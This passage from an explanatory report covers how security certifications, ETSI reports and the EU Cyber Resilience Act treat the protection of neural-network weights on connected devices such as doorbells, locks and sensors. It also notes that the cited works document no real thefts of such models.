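Most PSA certifications now follow SESIP, an evaluation method for the platforms that connected devices run on. SESIP describes security functions that a vendor can claim for a platform, such as encrypted storage, secure debugging and resistance to physical attackers. Someone assessing a product should check which of these functions the certificate covers, and whether the developer stored the model in the protected area.

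ETSI, a European standards organization, has published several reports on AI security. One lists model stealing as a threat to AI systems. Porsia and colleagues criticize two others for treating hardware as a trusted defence without fully examining how its design can expose a model. These reports are not binding, but ETSI's newer standard EN 304 223 sets baseline requirements for AI systems, including that developers who offer a model through an API guard against attacks by that route, for example by limiting the rate of access. Such measures suit a server much better than a device the attacker physically holds, such as a doorbell.

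The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers who sell connected products in the EU. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. From 11 December 2027, when most other duties start, they will also have to protect the confidentiality and integrity of stored data, in proportion to the risk. The Act doesn't mention neural-network weights or specify how difficult extracting them must be, so a doorbell could comply even if someone could copy its network in an afternoon.

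The four examples fall under different rules. The Act classes security cameras and smart door locks as "important" products, which face stricter assessment than ordinary ones, and secure elements as "critical" products. The vibration sensor would probably be an ordinary product. A heart monitor that counts as a medical device is exempt because EU medical device rules apply instead.

Standards for the secure chips are still being prepared. CEN-CENELEC's *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2025) separates the chip platform from the application that runs on it. CENELEC's draft covers the platform and requires resistance to attackers with moderate or high attack potential. A separate CEN draft, *prEN 18330* (2026), covers the application. Its publication is planned for 15 September 2027, less than three months before the Act's main duties begin. A certificate for the secure chip supports a claim of conformity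 only for the requirements and parts it covers. The lock's manufacturer would have to show conformity for the camera and the ordinary microcontroller separately.

### Evidence of real thefts

None of the works discussed here documents a criminal or competitor stealing a neural network from a microcontroller. Porsia and colleagues copied a complete model, but in a laboratory and through a flaw they had planted. The firmware survey covers real products but doesn't report that anyone took a neural network from them.

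This is weak evidence that such thefts are rare. The works are mostly experiments, technical surveys and evaluation guides, and finding real cases would take a dedicated search of court records, incident reports and product teardowns. Even that search could miss many. A manufacturer is unlikely to notice that somebody has read out a purchased device, and a competitor could train the stolen network further until it no longer matched the original.
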